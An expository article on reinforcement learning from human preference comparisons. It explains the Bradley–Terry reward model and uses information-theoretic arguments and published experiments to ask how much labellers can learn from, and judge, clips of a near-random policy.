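# Why human comparisons say little when a reinforcement-learning policy is near random

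## How does a system learn from comparisons of its behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, when nobody can write its goal as a formula. A person watches two short recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate program learns from hundreds or thousands of these choices to predict what people prefer, and the agent then learns to do what this program scores highly.

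The first comparisons are hard to make. Before a simulated one-legged robot is trained to hop to the right, the network that drives its joints has random weights, so its commands are close to noise. In one recording, the robot falls over and twitches on the floor for a second and a half, and in the other it falls the opposite way and twitches there. A labeller, the person who compares the recordings, must choose the better one, and what the agent first learns about hopping depends on that choice.

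### Policies, clips and rewards

An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions, usually a neural network. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a probability for each action in each state. At every time step the agent receives an observation, such as a game's screen or a robot's joint angles, the policy picks an action, and the environment moves to its next state. The resulting sequence of observations and actions is a *trajectory*, and a *clip* is a short piece of one, often one to two seconds long. A policy is *near-random* when it has had so little training that its behaviour has hardly anything to do with the task.

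A *reward* is a number assigned to each time step that measures how well the agent is doing, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a clip or a whole trajectory. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward from the environment, such as a game's score, and adjusts the policy until its returns are high. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to compute a suitable reward from the robot's sensors. The robot could instead learn from a *demonstration*, a recording of someone performing the task, but this requires someone who can perform it, which is hard when the robot's body has many joints and is unlike a human's.

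Comparing behaviours takes less effort from people because they only have to recognise better behaviour when it appears. This is the appeal of a method that starts from random behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. A person made these in less than an hour, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The same team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and found the resulting flip "a lot less elegant".

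### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues' system has two networks, a policy and a *reward model*, which predicts the reward for a given observation and action. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. The program cuts clips from the trajectories and puts them together in pairs. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it will show, has three separately trained reward models predict the winner of each, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions differ most.
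3. A labeller watches both clips of a pair and answers. Contractors took three to five seconds on average.
4. The program adjusts the reward models to fit the answers collected so far, and averages their outputs into one reward.
5. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return that the reward model predicts. The improved policy produces new trajectories, and the loop starts again.

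In this implementation the steps run at the same time, with clips, answers and updated weights passing between them. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the same loop as four phases that run one after another, beginning with "initially a random policy".

Training is circular, which causes most of the difficulty at the start. The labeller sees only clips of what the current policy does, the reward model learns only from the labeller's comparisons of those clips, and the policy improves only as far as the reward model is right. If no clip shows the robot getting off the ground, the labeller cannot favour that behaviour.

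### From a choice to a reward

A labeller's choice concerns a whole clip, while the policy needs a number at every step. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. In the version in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item in a comparison has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. For clips, the strength is $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip. The probability that a labeller prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

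$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 depends only on the difference between the two clips' returns. It is one half when the returns are equal and approaches one as clip 1's return increases relative to clip 2's. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

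Training needs a measure of how badly a prediction missed, and the usual choice is the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu(1) \ln P + \mu(2) \ln (1 - P)\right].$$

The sum runs over all recorded comparisons, and $\mu$ is the labeller's answer written as two weights, one for each clip. The loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to what the labeller chose.

Suppose the reward model predicts a return of 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The difference is 1, so $P$ is about 0.73. If the labeller picks the first clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the labeller picks the second, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or about 1.31, and the weights are adjusted more, which lowers the predicted rewards along the first clip and raises them along the second. A single answer doesn't show which moment of a clip led to the preference, so the reward model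 has to learn this from many clips that share some moments and differ in others. If the two predicted returns had differed by only 0.1, $P$ would have been 0.525, which is close to an even chance of either answer.

In one of two changes that bear on poor early clips, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people make some errors even on easy pairs. The predicted probability becomes $0.9P + 0.05$, which never exceeds 0.95, so one mistaken answer on an obvious pair does less damage.

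They also rescaled the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread before passing it to the policy, since adding the same amount to every step's reward would not change any of the predicted choices. The policy therefore receives an equally strong reward signal whether the reward model is based on thousands of careful answers or on almost nothing.

The basic method has changed little since. *PrefMoE* (2026), which combines several expert networks in one reward model, starts from the same formula and loss. So does *RENEW* (2026), although it uses the comparisons to correct a learned simulation of the environment.

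### What becomes of each answer

Labellers in the 2017 experiments had four keys: left, right, tie and "can't tell". The answers enter the data as follows.

| Answer | Weights $(\mu(1), \mu(2))$ | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Left clip is better | (1, 0) | Raises the left clip's predicted return relative to the right's |
| Right clip is better | (0, 1) | Raises the right clip's predicted return relative to the left's |
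| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | Draws the two predicted returns together |
| Can't tell | None: the program discards the pair | None |

A *tie* provides training data. Its loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the model gives both clips the same return. In the example with returns of 2 and 1, a tie would have a loss of 0.81, and training would narrow the gap between the returns. A *declined comparison*, the "can't tell" answer, takes up the labeller's time but adds no training data. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues kept the same scheme in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

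Many experiments replace the person with a *synthetic labeller*, a program that picks whichever clip has the higher return under the task's true reward and answers "tie" when the two are equal. It costs nothing to run and does not become less accurate over time, but it detects every difference in reward, however small, so it is a poor stand-in for a person when the clips are hard to tell apart.

### The comparisons that come before training

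The method deliberately includes comparisons of a near-random policy's behaviour. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected about 5,500 comparisons, 500 of them between clips from a randomly initialised network. They trained the reward model on those 500 for 200 passes before the policy began to learn. In the simulated robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from a randomly initialised network, so a budget of 700 comparisons included 175 of these.

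After that, the rate of questions fell. For Atari it was roughly proportional to $5/(T + 5)$, where $T$ is millions of frames of training, so it had dropped to half its initial value by five million frames and to a third by ten million. The robotics tasks used the same formula with 2 in place of 5.

The stated aim of spending so many answers on the agent's worst behaviour was to avoid "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained reward model. Christiano and colleagues do not explain how that would happen, but it could happen through the training loop. An untrained reward model still outputs numbers, and rescaling makes them as large as a trained model's. A policy trained on them will settle into whatever behaviour happens to score highest, perhaps lying still. The clips then show little else, so the labeller has no way to steer the agent towards anything better.

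When the same team instead gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies were very long. The falling schedule, which the team calls "label annealing", is a compromise between having a decent reward model at the start and having one that stays accurate as the agent reaches new situations.

Later implementations by other people have kept this arrangement. In the worked example for *rl-teacher*, the version OpenAI released, a simulated arm moves at random without learning, and the program then waits until a person has labelled 175 pairs. *Preference Comparisons*, a documentation page for the imitation software library, sets the default number of initial comparisons at a tenth of the total and gives the same reason for collecting them.

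In *learning from human preferences*, an independent reproduction, about half of the labelling time went on an agent that could not yet drive. Training the agent to keep level with other cars in the driving game Enduro took about two and a half hours. The person spent the first hour making 500 comparisons of random driving. Training the reward model took the next half hour, and training the policy took the last hour, while the person continued labelling.

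Despite the wide adoption, it is hard to say whether that hour is well spent. Christiano and colleagues tested six variations of their method, but none removed or shrank the opening batch. Their results do show that the method can still work from a random start. With 700 human answers, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, though the results for human labellers come from a single run per task. Those tasks are also easier to start learning, because their rewards depend on distances, positions and speeds, and even a robot moving at random shifts a little to one side or the other. In a task with a *sparse reward*, which is zero except at rare events, such small movements rarely change the reward.

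### Two reasons why an early comparison can fail

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) write in *PEBBLE* that early in training, a random policy provides neither good *state coverage* (the range of possible situations the agent has visited) nor coherent behaviour, so the pairs are "quite limited and likely difficult for human teachers to judge". This passage combines two problems with different causes.

One limit on what the system can learn is the content of the clips. If the agent has explored only a few of the possible states, the clips may show nothing relevant to the task, and even the most careful observer could not give useful feedback by comparing them. Ibarz and colleagues warn that, with too little variety in the trajectories, the human "can't convey much meaningful information to the agent".

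In other cases, the clips differ in a way that matters, but the labeller fails to see it. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that the pairs its algorithm chose often looked identical to people although the robot's joints were in slightly different positions, so its experimenters added a "skip" key. In a test with human participants, *DAPPER* (2025) found that people called around 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, so those pairs did contain meaningful differences.

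The two causes need different remedies. Wider exploration can produce clips with more to compare, but it will not by itself make them easier to judge. A longer clip or a better camera angle may help the labellers, but it does not help an agent that has never come near the task. Experiments with a synthetic labeller can partly separate the causes, because the labeller detects every difference in true reward, so a failure to learn from its answers cannot be due to missed differences.

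Human labels are more ambiguous, because a "tie" can mean either that the clips are equally good or that the labeller missed a difference. If both toppled robots end up exactly where they started, neither clip shows any progress to reward, and "tie" is the correct answer. If one of them has slid a centimetre to the right, its clip shows slight progress, but a labeller who overlooks it will also press "tie". The program stores (0.5, 0.5) in both cases.

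## How much can a comparison of two poor clips teach?

*RIME* (2024), which presents a method for learning from mistaken labels, calls the comparisons from an initial random policy "uninstructive". How little a labeller's choices can teach, even if the labeller overlooks nothing, depends on the kind of reward. If only rare events earn a reward, most pairs of early clips are exactly equal in reward. If the reward varies with something like speed, almost every pair differs, but often by very little.

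### Rewards for rare events

Suppose a robot arm earns a reward of 1 for pressing a button and 0 for everything else. A near-random policy makes the arm flail, and in a fraction $q$ of its clips the arm happens to hit the button. In a pair of clips drawn at random, the chance that the left clip succeeds and the right one fails is $q(1-q)$, and the chance of the reverse is the same. A pair therefore separates a success from a failure with probability

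$$2q(1-q).$$

In all other pairs the returns are equal, so a perfect labeller answers "tie". The table gives the expected numbers for 500 pairs, the size of the opening batch in the 2017 Atari experiments.

| Share of clips with a success, $q$ | Success against failure | Both fail | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 499 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 490 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 405 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 210 | 245 | 45 |
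| 0.5 | 250 | 125 | 125 |

If a policy hits the button in 30% of its clips, a batch of 500 pairs will contain about 210 separating pairs, in which only one clip shows a hit. That is 21 times as many as at a 1% hit rate, where the labeller would have to compare about 10,600 pairs to find 210. At four seconds a pair, this would take nearly twelve hours, compared with 33 minutes for 500 pairs. At a 0.1% hit rate, there is a 37% chance that a batch of 500 contains no separating pairs.

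Pairing the same clips differently hardly helps. At a 1% success rate, the 1,000 clips in the batch contain about ten successes, and random pairing already puts nearly all of them next to a failure. Even if the labeller compared each success with dozens of failures, the reward model would still have only about ten examples of a pressed button.

Many wrong rules can fit ten examples. Take a rule that has nothing to do with the button, such as preferring the clip in which the arm ends up further to the left. It picks the right winner of a separating pair half the time, so it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all ten right. A neural network can represent a huge number of such rules. Out of a million, roughly a thousand would fit all ten answers, while practically none would fit the answers to 210 separating pairs.

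This calculation assumes that labellers judge clips only by the task's reward, but people may use a more generous standard. In the driving game Enduro, a policy acting at random seldom passes another car, and Christiano and colleagues found that the agent had trouble learning from a synthetic labeller that counted only the game's score. Their human labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their comparisons outperformed A3C, a standard algorithm that learned from the score itself. This was a single run, but the human labellers plausibly helped by replacing a sparse reward with one that varied by degrees, which gave many more pairs a winner.

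### Rewards that vary by degrees

When the reward is graded, two clips almost never have exactly the same return, so the number of ties is a poor measure of how much we can learn from comparing them. *Fisher information* instead measures how much each answer narrows down the unknown reward. It describes how sharply the probability of an answer changes when the reward changes slightly. With many answers, the variance of the best estimate is approximately one divided by the total information.

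The calculation is simplest for a reward that is linear in *features*, which are measurable properties of a clip such as the distance the robot covered. Let $\phi$ be the list of a clip's features and $w$ the list of their unknown weights, so that the clip's return is $w \cdot \phi$. If $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two clips' features, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \Delta\phi}}.$$

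Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out. Write $y = 1$ if the labeller prefers clip 1 and $y = 0$ otherwise. The logarithm of the answer's probability, $\ln L$, is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. Since $p$ changes with $w$ at the rate $p(1-p)\Delta\phi$, the slope of $\ln L$ simplifies to $(y-p)\Delta\phi$. The Fisher information is the average of the squared slope. The average of $(y-p)^2$ is the variance of a yes-or-no answer, $p(1-p)$, which gives

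$$I = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}.$$

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) sums this formula over all pairs to choose comparisons for language models. The formula multiplies how unpredictable the answer is by how much the clips differ. These two factors work against each other, because the more two clips differ in return, the easier it is to predict which one wins.

With a single feature whose true weight is 1, the information is $p(1-p)\Delta\phi^2$. The last column of the table shows roughly how many answers it takes to estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.1.

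| Difference $\Delta\phi$ | Chance that the better clip wins, $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Information per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.249 | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.42 | 240 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.076 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.17 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

When two clips are nearly identical, the answer is close to a coin flip whatever the weight is. At a difference of 0.1, the better clip would win 55% of the time if the weight were 2 instead of 52.5% if it were 1, and telling those rates apart takes a great many answers. At four seconds each, the 40,000 answers needed at this difference would take about 44 hours, while the 240 needed at a difference of 2 would take 16 minutes.

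The information peaks where $\Delta\phi \tanh(\Delta\phi/2) = 2$, at a difference of about 2.4. The most useful pair is therefore one where the labeller picks the better clip eleven times out of twelve. The occasional choice of the worse clip still shows how large the weight is.

At a difference of 10, the labeller practically never prefers the worse clip, and would give the same answers if the weight were twice as large. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which provides little information about how good either player is. Obvious pairs also weaken theoretical guarantees. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper limit on how many rounds of comparison their algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy. The limit is proportional to the largest possible value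 of $1/(p(1-p))$ for any pair, which is about 22,000 if returns can differ by 10.

Occasional careless answers make obvious pairs even less useful for estimating the weight. If the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information at a difference of 0.1 falls only from 0.0025 to 0.0020, and at a difference of 2 it falls from 0.42 to 0.27. At a difference of 10 it falls from 0.0045 to 0.0000035, because when the labeller prefers the worse clip, that answer is almost certainly random.

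A pair of toppled robots, one of which has slid slightly further than the other, belongs at the top of the table. If their returns differ by 0.1, it would take about 1,100 comparisons to have a 95% chance of learning even whether sliding to the right is good or bad. The 2017 robotics experiments began with 175 comparisons, which would be enough if the returns typically differed by about 0.25.

These figures assume a labeller who makes the errors that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A synthetic labeller never misses a difference, so in this one-feature example a single answer from it shows whether the weight is positive or negative.

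Random actions do not always produce near-identical clips. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) built a pool of 500,000 pairs entirely from random actions, and their system learned simulated users' rewards by having them compare pairs from that pool. In their driving task, the car received only five random steering and acceleration commands, each lasting ten time steps, so it followed a definite path instead of jittering. They also scaled every feature to a variance of 1 under random actions. If the features are uncorrelated, the returns of two random clips then typically differ by about 1.4, well inside the useful range. The scaling in effect assumes that users can notice differences of the size that random actions produce, which may not be true for a robot twitching on the floor.

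### Why an unpredictable answer can be worthless

A system may find the winner of a pair hard to predict for two reasons. It may not know what the labeller wants, which the answer would help it learn, or the labeller may be choosing more or less at random, in which case there is nothing to learn. So the pair whose winner is hardest to predict is not always the best one to ask about.

*Mutual information* separates the two. It is the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward, and Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, write it in a form that is easy to calculate:

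$$\text{information} = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(y \mid w)\right].$$

$H$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the noise, which is the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, averaged over the weights that are still possible. Bıyık and colleagues describe the first term as the robot's uncertainty and the second as the human's.

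If a system considers it equally likely that its labeller wants the robot to move right ($w = 1$) or left ($w = -1$), it gives each clip in any pair a 50% chance of winning. Its total uncertainty about the winner is therefore always one bit, but how much of that bit is noise depends on the clips.

- If the clips are identical, the labeller flips a coin under either hypothesis. The noise is also one bit, so the answer carries $1 - 1 = 0$ bits of information.
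- If one robot ends up 2 units further right, the labeller picks the preferred direction 88% of the time. The noise is 0.53 bits, and the answer carries 0.47.
- If the gap is 10 units, the labeller is practically certain to pick the preferred direction, and the answer carries 0.999 bits.

The 10-unit pair is the most informative of the three here, even though it has almost no Fisher information. Fisher information measures how well an answer refines an estimate that is already close to the truth, but here the direction is still unknown. Once the direction is known and the remaining question is whether the weight is 0.5 or 1, the 10-unit pair provides only 0.003 bits and the 2-unit pair 0.026. Obvious pairs are therefore most useful at the start of training, when a near-random policy is least likely to produce them.

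A method that chooses comparisons only by how unpredictable the answer is can end up choosing two identical clips. Bıyık and colleagues proved this for *volume removal*, then a popular method, which scores a question by how many hypotheses about the reward the answer is expected to rule out. Two identical clips get the highest possible score, although the answer cannot reveal anything. Scoring by mutual information gives the same pair the lowest possible score. Volume removal still worked fairly well in practice, because the search for the best pair usually stopped at a more useful one.

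They also give a less extreme example, in which a robot is learning how fast to move and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. It might try to halve the range by asking its user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which would be an excellent question if the user could tell the two speeds apart.

This kind of selection can still work when judgments are noisy. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated judges who rank items such as student essays by comparing them in pairs. At low to moderate noise, asking about the pair with the most uncertain outcome recovered the ranking best. At the highest noise levels, it was better to choose the pair whose answer was expected to spread the items' estimated scores furthest apart relative to the remaining uncertainty.

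In the same simulations, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect when noise was moderate. The other 70% still favoured the better item, and the random choices cancelled out on average. But when two clips are identical, every answer is random, so collecting more answers doesn't help.

### What a tie teaches

When two clips both have zero reward, a perfect labeller can call them a tie without guessing. Christiano and colleagues argue in a footnote that such ties do not ruin the method. Ties were relatively common in Atari games with sparse rewards, but they never made up a large majority of the data because the labeller compared clips rather than single moments. They also write that ties still provide significant information "as long as they are not too common".

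When rewarded events are rare, longer clips make it more likely that only one clip in a pair contains an event. If an event has a 1% chance of happening at each time step, independently of the others, about 10 of 500 pairs of single steps have an event in only one of the two steps. A 25-step clip contains at least one event 22% of the time, so about 173 of 500 pairs have an event in only one clip. Longer clips help less if the events come in bursts.

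Training on a tie draws the two predicted returns together, and the slope of its loss with respect to the weights shows which features this affects:

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\Delta\phi.$$

If the clips have the same features, $\Delta\phi$ is zero and the tie doesn't change the weights. If they differ and the model scores one higher, training on the tie shrinks the weights responsible. In the button task, if the arm ended up on the left in only one of two failed clips, a tie between them counts against the rule that the arm should end up there. Ties can therefore eliminate many of the rules that happen to fit ten separating pairs.

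Ties cannot teach the reward model which behaviour to reward. A model that gives every clip the same reward fits any number of ties perfectly, whether the labeller wants the button pressed or the arm held still.

Ties also become less informative as they become more common, because they are easier to predict. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) applies the formula for mutual information to questions with three possible answers, and the formula also works for left, right and tie. If the labeller makes no errors, the information from a comparison equals the uncertainty about its answer beforehand. For a system that has an accurate estimate of how often random clips succeed but cannot yet recognise a success, a comparison provides 1.4 bits on average when 30% of clips succeed, and a tie provides 0.79. When 1% of clips succeed, the average falls to 0.16 bits and a tie provides only 0.03. A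 pair with one success and one failure then provides 6.7 bits, but only one pair in fifty is of this kind.

These numbers are consistent with the footnote, including its condition, although none of the 2017 team's six ablations varied the share of ties. The closest experimental support comes from Bıyık and colleagues, who let simulated users answer "About Equal" and compared keeping those answers with discarding them. Across 100 simulated reward functions, keeping the answers improved learning in three of four tasks and made very little difference in the fourth.

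In the experiment, "About Equal" means that the user could not perceive a difference. The experiment's model gives this answer a 46% chance when the returns are equal, 22% when they differ by 2 and under 2% when they differ by 5. The answer therefore suggests that two graded returns are close together, which is different from a tie between two zero-reward clips. The experiment supports keeping ties as data, but it does not show what happens when nearly every answer is a tie.

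### From falling to walking

Even a large set of clear answers may cover the wrong behaviour. Consider a two-legged robot whose return depends on how gently it lands and how long its strides are, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. An untrained policy only ever falls over, so the stride length is zero in every clip. If the landings in a pair differ by 2 and $w_1$ is 1, the Fisher information of one answer is

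$$p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After 1,000 such answers, the information about landing is 420, enough to estimate $w_1$ to within about 0.05. The information about striding is still zero. A reward model with $w_2 = -5$ would penalise the robot for walking, one with $w_2 = 0$ would ignore walking, and one with $w_2 = 5$ would reward it. All three predict the same winner with the same probability for every pair of falls, so they have the same loss.

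Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear rewards. Their bound on the unknown weights tightens only along the directions in which the compared trajectories differed. They add that a reinforcement learner can't freely choose which trajectories to compare, because it must first reach them by exploring. Random actions may not reach them. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) warn in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* that random actions explore too little in many domains.

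The same problem arises in a neural network, even though it has no separate weight for stride length. Many settings of its weights fit the falls equally well but give different outputs for walking, and the random starting weights can affect which setting training reaches. The error could also be systematic. If the gentler falls happen to involve less joint movement, the network may learn that movement is bad, which would rank the falls correctly but place walking below lying still.

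Testing the reward model on more of the same data would not reveal this, because a model trained on falls can do well on new pairs of falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, by whether its predicted probabilities match how often it is right, and by the behaviour it leads to. Of these three checks, only the behaviour would reveal the problem.

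Mutual information does not avoid the problem by itself, because an answer can reveal a lot about the reward model's weights without improving the predictions that matter. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticizes Houlsby and colleagues' measure for this and argues that a system should consider which inputs it will later make predictions about. For the two-legged robot, those inputs include walking, which no clip has shown yet.

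How much a comparison of two poor clips can teach depends on whether good and bad behaviour share the features that determine the reward. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, most of the rewards were linear in features such as speed. A robot that slides to the right on its side and one that hops to the right both have a rightward speed, so a reward model that has learned to reward speed from clips of sliding can also give sensible rewards for hopping. In the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, the team also asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and the agent learned better from their answers than from the synthetic labeller's. People could express this preference only when one of the two robots was more upright than the other.

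## Can people tell poor behaviour apart?

When one toppled robot is slightly more upright than the other, the labeller still has to notice the difference and decide that it matters. Poor behaviour can make this hard in three ways.

Clips of poor behaviour may look alike. If two pendulums have both fallen and one swings a few degrees higher, a labeller who watches for a second and a half may well miss the difference.

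The clips may also show different kinds of failure that have no agreed order. For example, one hopping robot falls and slides a little to the right, while another stays in place but keeps its body off the ground. People can see the difference but could reasonably disagree about which robot is closer to hopping.

The behaviour may also be too incoherent to interpret. In the Atari game Qbert, the player hops between blocks to change their colour while avoiding enemies, and a clip of aimless hopping lasts less than two seconds. The agent never got past the first level when it learned from human answers, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that such clips confused their labellers. With a synthetic labeller, the agent eventually performed nearly as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning. The clips therefore contained enough information to learn from, and the problem was probably that people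 had trouble judging them.

### Rules for ranking failures

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues told contractors how to rank failures. For the one-legged Hopper, contractors were to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right, and to treat moving left as worse than staying still. If the two robots had moved about equally far, contractors were to prefer the one with the higher centre. For the four-legged Ant, they were to consider first whether the robot was upright, then the height of its centre, and to use speed to the right only to break ties.

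Suppose one fallen robot has slid to the right and the other is holding its body higher. A labeller using the Hopper rule would choose the one that slid, while a labeller using the Ant rule would choose the other. The clips don't show which rule is correct. Without a written rule, each labeller would have to make one up, and a reward model trained on several people's answers would be trained on contradictory labels.

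Some rules ranked clips that the reward might score equally. In the Reacher task, a robot arm should keep its tip close to a target. The instructions ranked a clip in which the tip stayed at an intermediate distance throughout above one in which it was near for a while and then far away. If the reward falls in proportion to the distance, these two clips can have the same return.

In their instructions for the pendulum task, where the pendulum should point upwards, Christiano and colleagues warned contractors to expect "a lot of ties" when it had fallen and many "can't tells" when it was off the side of the screen. Contractors were to prefer a pendulum that was visible and still up to one that was out of view. The paper doesn't report how often they answered "tie" or "can't tell" in any task.

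The Atari contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging clips of it, because short clips often make little sense to someone who has never played. Even very short clips took people a while to understand, so the team chose the shortest clip length at which judging time grew in proportion to length.

Rules and practice can't help people judge something the video doesn't show. The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching can't see torques. A synthetic labeller using the standard reward would still have detected them.

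### Similar clips

The most direct measurements of human accuracy vary the gap in true return between two clips. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) used such measurements to motivate a new way of choosing pairs. Labellers watched pairs of 1.5-second clips from simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged "cheetah" run as fast as possible, and picked the better clip in each pair. They judged 60 pairs for each gap size. The smaller the gap, the less often they picked the clip with the higher true return.

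This is what the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so the result supports the usual method as much as it exposes a weakness in it. The test conditions were also favourable, because the labellers were members of the research team who knew the tasks well and had written tie-breaking rules much like those of 2017. With only 60 answers per gap, a match rate of 75% would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

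A labeller in this experiment could tell the behaviours apart, follow the instructions perfectly and still disagree with the programmed reward. The instructions for the running walker put standing upright ahead of speed, while the reward combines its components using a formula.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labellers who may decline a pair decline the ones they would get wrong, counting refusals and errors separately. The gaps in return were 300, 100 and 10 in two robot-arm tasks, and 30, 10 and 1 in a walking task. As the gap shrank, people declined more pairs and also made more errors on the pairs they answered.

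The same team reports results from a walking task in which people labelled 100 pairs per run, over three runs. When an earlier method called OPRL chose the pairs, people answered 53% of them and were right on 67% of those. Per 100 pairs, that is about 36 correct answers, 18 wrong ones and 47 refusals, so a third of the labels were wrong even though people had declined many doubtful pairs. When CLARIFY chose clearer pairs, people answered 63% and were right on 87% of those, or about 55 correct answers and 8 wrong ones.

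Both experiments varied how similar the compared behaviours were but did not control for their quality. Two excellent runs that differ by one point of return are in the same group as two clumsy falls that differ by one point, so neither result shows whether people find poor behaviour harder to judge than good behaviour.

### Poor clips

Some simulated labellers use one threshold to skip poor clips and another to call two clips equal. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that imitates imperfect human answers, the program skips a pair if both clips have returns below the first threshold. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) keeps both rules and applies the one for low returns first, so it can discard two poor clips even if one is clearly better. With a fixed threshold for low returns, such a labeller would skip most pairs from a near-random policy.

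People don't seem that reluctant. Only one published study appears to track human answers through the stages of training. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk or run. They collected labels for 200 pairs of clips every 20,000 training steps, for ten rounds. Of the 2,033 people who took part, 50 judged each pair. They could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell", and the most popular answer became the label.

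The first round came after 1,000 steps of random actions and 9,000 steps in which the walker explored without a task. Its behaviour was still mostly unstructured, though probably more varied than that of an untrained network. The crowd gave an answer for 173 of the 200 pairs and rejected the other 27 as impossible to judge. No later round had more rejections.

The raters' answers often conflicted. *Fleiss' kappa* measures agreement among many raters, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If there were only two answers and both were equally common overall, a kappa of 0.1 would mean that two people agree on 55% of pairs, as they would if each person picked the more popular clip about 66% of the time. At a kappa of 0.45, each person would pick the more popular clip about 84% of the time.

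A majority vote hides most of this disagreement. If 50 people each have a 66% chance of picking the more popular clip, the majority picks it about 99% of the time. In ordinary training, only one person labels each pair, so the early labels would be far less consistent than the crowd's majority votes. Agreement also varied between pairs. In the first round, roughly 30 of the 200 pairs had a kappa of about 0.5, so people may have agreed very little on the rest.

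Metcalf and colleagues could show the same first-round clips for all three tasks because no policy had yet learned anything about its task. The table compares the crowd's labels with a synthetic labeller's. Each score is the return of a policy trained on one set of labels, divided by the return of a policy trained on the true reward for the same length of time.

| Task | Crowd and synthetic labels match | Score with crowd labels | Score with synthetic labels |
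|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The clips looked equally similar whether people were judging walking or running, but the match rate was 17 percentage points lower for running. Part of the difficulty must therefore be in relating the behaviour to the task. When two bodies are both flailing, it is presumably easier to tell which is closer to walking than which is closer to running.

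The crowd's labels often disagreed with the true reward, but they trained better policies than the synthetic labels did. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the better policies to ties. The synthetic labeller picked a winner in every first-round pair, however small the difference, while the crowd called some pairs equal. Each tie also counts as a mismatch and lowers the match rate, so when people did choose a winner, they were right more often than the rate in the table. A tie is arguably the better label when the difference is tiny, because it keeps the reward model from treating a trivial difference as important.

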